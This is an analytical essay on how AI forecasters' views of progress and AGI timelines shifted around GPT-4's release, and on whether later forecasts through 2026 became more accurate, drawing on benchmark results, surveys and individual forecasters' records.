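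A result can change someone's belief about how fast AI is progressing without changing their belief about whether scaling is sufficient for AGI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that AI is in a period of fast progress, and that a certain result has a 17% chance of happening if it is and a 1% chance if it isn't. The result's overall probability is then 5%, as in the bottom row of the first table. When it happens, their confidence in fast progress should rise from 25% to 85%. If they think fast progress is equally likely whether or not scaling is sufficient, their confidence that it is sufficient should stay at 20%. This is roughly the position of someone who shortened their timeline in 2023 but still thought that AGI needed new ideas.

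Benchmark contests were badly suited to finding the cause. Steinhardt's rules in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) allowed any training that did not use the test questions. A high score therefore counted the same whether it came from a bigger model, more mathematical text or a new method.

The creators of MATH had made a clear claim about cause, though. They wrote in 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, so that substantial progress would need better algorithms "rather than just scale", as Cotra quotes them. By June 2023 a version of GPT-4 with further training had reached 69.6%. Steinhardt guessed where the 18-point gain over Minerva had come from:

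| Probable source | Points |
|---|---|
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 4 |
| A larger model | 5 |
| More training data | 2 |
| Training on the model's own worked solutions | 8 |
| Less text specifically about mathematics | −1 |

The first three sources add up to 11 of the 18 points, and all are forms of scaling or of doing it well. The 8 points came from having the model write step-by-step solutions, keeping those that reached the right answer, and training it on them. The researchers had done this only to make the solutions easier to read, but Steinhardt noted that the same technique had raised scores elsewhere. The technique also resembles the reinforcement learning that later produced reasoning models.

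If his guesses are right, the MATH paper was only partly wrong, because it underestimated scale but nearly half of this gain came from a change in method. He attributed GPT-4's MMLU score mainly to scale, because OpenAI had obtained it with no special training for the test and only five examples in the prompt. OpenAI had disclosed too little for him to check either judgement. The two judgements suggest that scale improved knowledge more than multi-step mathematics, which fits the later comparison between GPT-4.5 and reasoning models.

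Hardly anyone asked researchers directly whether they had changed their minds about what drives AI progress, but AI Impacts came closest. In 2022 it asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if algorithms had improved half as much, and the median answer was 50% less. For a scenario where the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, the median answer was 60% less (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). In 2023 cheaper computing was again the most important of five inputs in their answers, while algorithms had dropped to joint last with researchers' effort.

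This could mean researchers had come to give scale more of the credit. But many answered 0% or 100%, which suggests they had misunderstood the question. AI Impacts also thought the answers for the five inputs were too similar to support the idea that cheap computing drives most progress. And the question was about the past decade, not about what AGI will need.

### Judging from the present or from the trend

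Steinhardt thought people kept being surprised because of how they forecast. In *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), he distinguished two methods. A zeroth-order forecast starts from what AI can do today and adds improvements that "feel reasonable". A first-order forecast measures how fast AI has been improving, continues that rate, and then considers reasons it might speed up or slow down.

Suppose a model scores 20% on a test one year and 40% the next. Someone judging from the current model's mistakes might expect 45% the year after, while someone extending the trend in a straight line would expect 60%. If the score does reach 60%, only the first person will be surprised, though both saw the same model. Much of the surprise at GPT-4 probably arose this way. A person who had tried ChatGPT in December 2022 could easily picture something slightly better, and GPT-4 came out only three and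 a half months later.

In 2021, however, the MATH benchmark had no useful trend to extend. Larger models did slightly better, and extending that pattern would have led to the same wrong conclusion that the benchmark's creators reached. By July 2022, Steinhardt had Minerva's result and several possible improvements to add up, and his forecast was much better.

He forecast that by 2030 language models would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems, while the surveyed researchers thought AI was still decades from publishable proofs. Language models had proved famous open theorems by late 2026, so his method came much closer than the survey, though he probably still underestimated the pace of progress.

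*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) contrasts extrapolating from past abilities with reasoning from first principles. The second approach considers the computing power of the human brain, how much training data exists for a task, and how expensive it is to tell a model whether it succeeded, among other things. Hinton's argument that digital copies can share what they learn is also a first-principles argument. Steinhardt credits Hinton with it and used it in his own forecast. People can accept such an argument without having been surprised by any model, which is one reason Hinton's new estimate could come before GPT-4's release.

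A trend line also doesn't show what causes it. Scores may rise steadily for five years because each new model is larger, or because researchers find another method whenever the last one stops producing gains. Either cause would justify the same short timeline, but only the first would support the claim that scaling is sufficient for AGI.

### What moved each person and group

GPT-4 is one possible explanation for the shift in views during 2022 and 2023. Others are ChatGPT, the specialist models of 2022, a first experience of using any language model, constant press coverage and the example of people who had already changed their minds.

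A bet that Barnett lost shows that GPT-4 can get credit for a change in expectations that came before it. In 2022 he and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu thought that claims of very short timelines were exaggerated, and bet that no more than one of a list of milestones, including high scores on MMLU and MATH, would be reached by 2026. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release. Dated notes that he and Besiroglu added to their offer, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, show that he already expected to lose on 4 November 2022, before ChatGPT was out. Besiroglu did not concede until December 2023.

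The table below gives a judgement of how much GPT-4's own abilities contributed in each case.

| Who | GPT-4's contribution | Main rival causes | How firm the attribution is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Nearly all | None of importance | Very firm; he had published a forecast and placed a bet |
| The *Sparks* authors | Nearly all | None of importance | Fairly firm; they used GPT-4 for months, but recalled their earlier views afterwards |
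| Yudkowsky | Large | ChatGPT | Moderate; he named GPT-4, but had no recorded forecast of it |
| Bengio | Substantial | ChatGPT; his own research | Moderate; he described each step, but from memory |
| Hinton | Small | PaLM; his argument about copying | Fairly firm; the exact date of one interview is uncertain |
| Hofstadter | Small | Chess, Go, translation and ChatGPT | Moderate; he gave the list himself, but from memory |
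| Barnett | Small | Models of 2022 | Very firm; he dated his change of mind |
| Samotsvety | None | ChatGPT; more time to think | Very firm; it forecast before the release |
| Metaculus forecasters | At most a minor part | PaLM and Gato; newcomers; ChatGPT | Firm on timing, weak on ChatGPT against GPT-4 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Unknown | ChatGPT; press attention; different respondents | Weak; 14 months separate the surveys |

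Of the other possible causes, ChatGPT is the hardest to separate from GPT-4. Bengio told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he and many others had been surprised by a "giant leap", and gave "systems like ChatGPT" as his example. By then people often used the name for the whole family of models, so he may not have meant the older model. The academics who told Cotra privately that GPT-4 had surprised them are better evidence of GPT-4's separate effect, because many had already used ChatGPT.

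First-hand use probably mattered a great deal, but mostly by bringing older evidence to people's attention. Minerva's score appeared in a paper for specialists, and a public release of Minerva would very likely have startled many of the people whom ChatGPT startled later. It can be entirely reasonable for people to change their views this way, since they learned something new to them, but they were responding to progress made before GPT-4's release in March 2023.

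Press attention and other people's changes of view are the least well documented causes, because almost nobody says that a newspaper or a colleague changed their mind, even when it is true. Their influence might explain why predicted dates for AGI moved by 13 years between the two surveys while those for tasks moved by one, but there are other possible explanations. Hinton's departure from Google and the open letters on AI risk also came between the surveys.

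GPT-4's abilities explain nearly all of the change in views among a few people who tested it closely, and a minority of the change in reliably dated forecasts. Many people were surprised, but among those who followed the research, much of the surprise was about the 2022 models. For the large group of researchers in the survey, nobody can say how much of the change came from GPT-4's abilities and how much from surprise.

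### Have forecasters become harder to surprise?

If people had learned from 2022 and 2023, their later forecasts should be more accurate, and their remaining errors should include both overestimates and underestimates. In the first good test, the website AI Digest asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI reviewed the answers.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
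|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, tasks from cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
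| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This record is much better than Hypermind's in 2022. Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact and one was too high. On Cybench, some forecasters had not looked at the trend, and others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, though many had assumed it would double or triple.

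The respondents were not typical, though. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast about equally well, so accuracy on next year's benchmarks did not support one group's timeline over the other's. Someone can predict the scores accurately and still think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AGI is.

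Readers of the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini did worse at judging their own uncertainty. He asked them for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions such as how an AI system would rank in a programming contest by 2027. According to *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025), the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of the people could be right, whatever happened. Optimists and pessimists were both overconfident.

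Ajeya Cotra, who had urged experts in 2023 to register forecasts, registered her own on 14 January 2026. She forecast the time horizon of the best AI model at the end of the year, meaning the length of software task it could complete half the time. The best model in January had a horizon of about 5 hours, and she expected 24, with a range of 15 to 40. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, by METR's estimate (corrected from 14.5 because of an error). She now guessed that the best model's horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

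She had extrapolated a trend, as Steinhardt recommends, but she had several to choose from. A horizon of 5 hours that doubles every d days will be 5 × 2^(365/d) hours after a year.

| Period used to measure the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 106 days | 54 hours |

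Cotra had relied mainly on the slowest trend and adjusted it upwards. In hindsight she thought the previous year alone would have been a better guide than the previous seven years. Relying on a single year would fail whenever a fast year is a fluke. The measurements are also rough. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because few of METR's tasks are long enough to test such a model.

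The writer Benjamin Todd made the same kind of mistake. In August 2025 he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the forecasting panel he had joined. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025, as the AI Digest group had expected, and 94% by September 2026. Todd explained that he hadn't known whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he had often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new. He had also thought in percentage points, although low scores tend to multiply. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, a similar improvement from 10% would bring it closer to 20% than to 12%.

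Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over a thousand AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. GPT-4 and the first reasoning model had appeared before the December 2024 survey, yet the researchers' date was no earlier than the one they gave in 2023.

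Forecasters did better on some questions about the wider world. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected little effect on total employment or economic output so far. They have also learned to forecast benchmarks a year ahead, at least if they follow the field closely. But their errors about AI's abilities since 2021 have mostly been in one direction, while an unbiased forecaster should underestimate progress about as often as overestimate it.

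These later surprises are weak evidence for the sufficiency claim for the same reason GPT-4 was. Todd attributes the continued progress to larger pre-training runs, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. A forecaster who expected too little progress in 2025 may have underestimated any of these.
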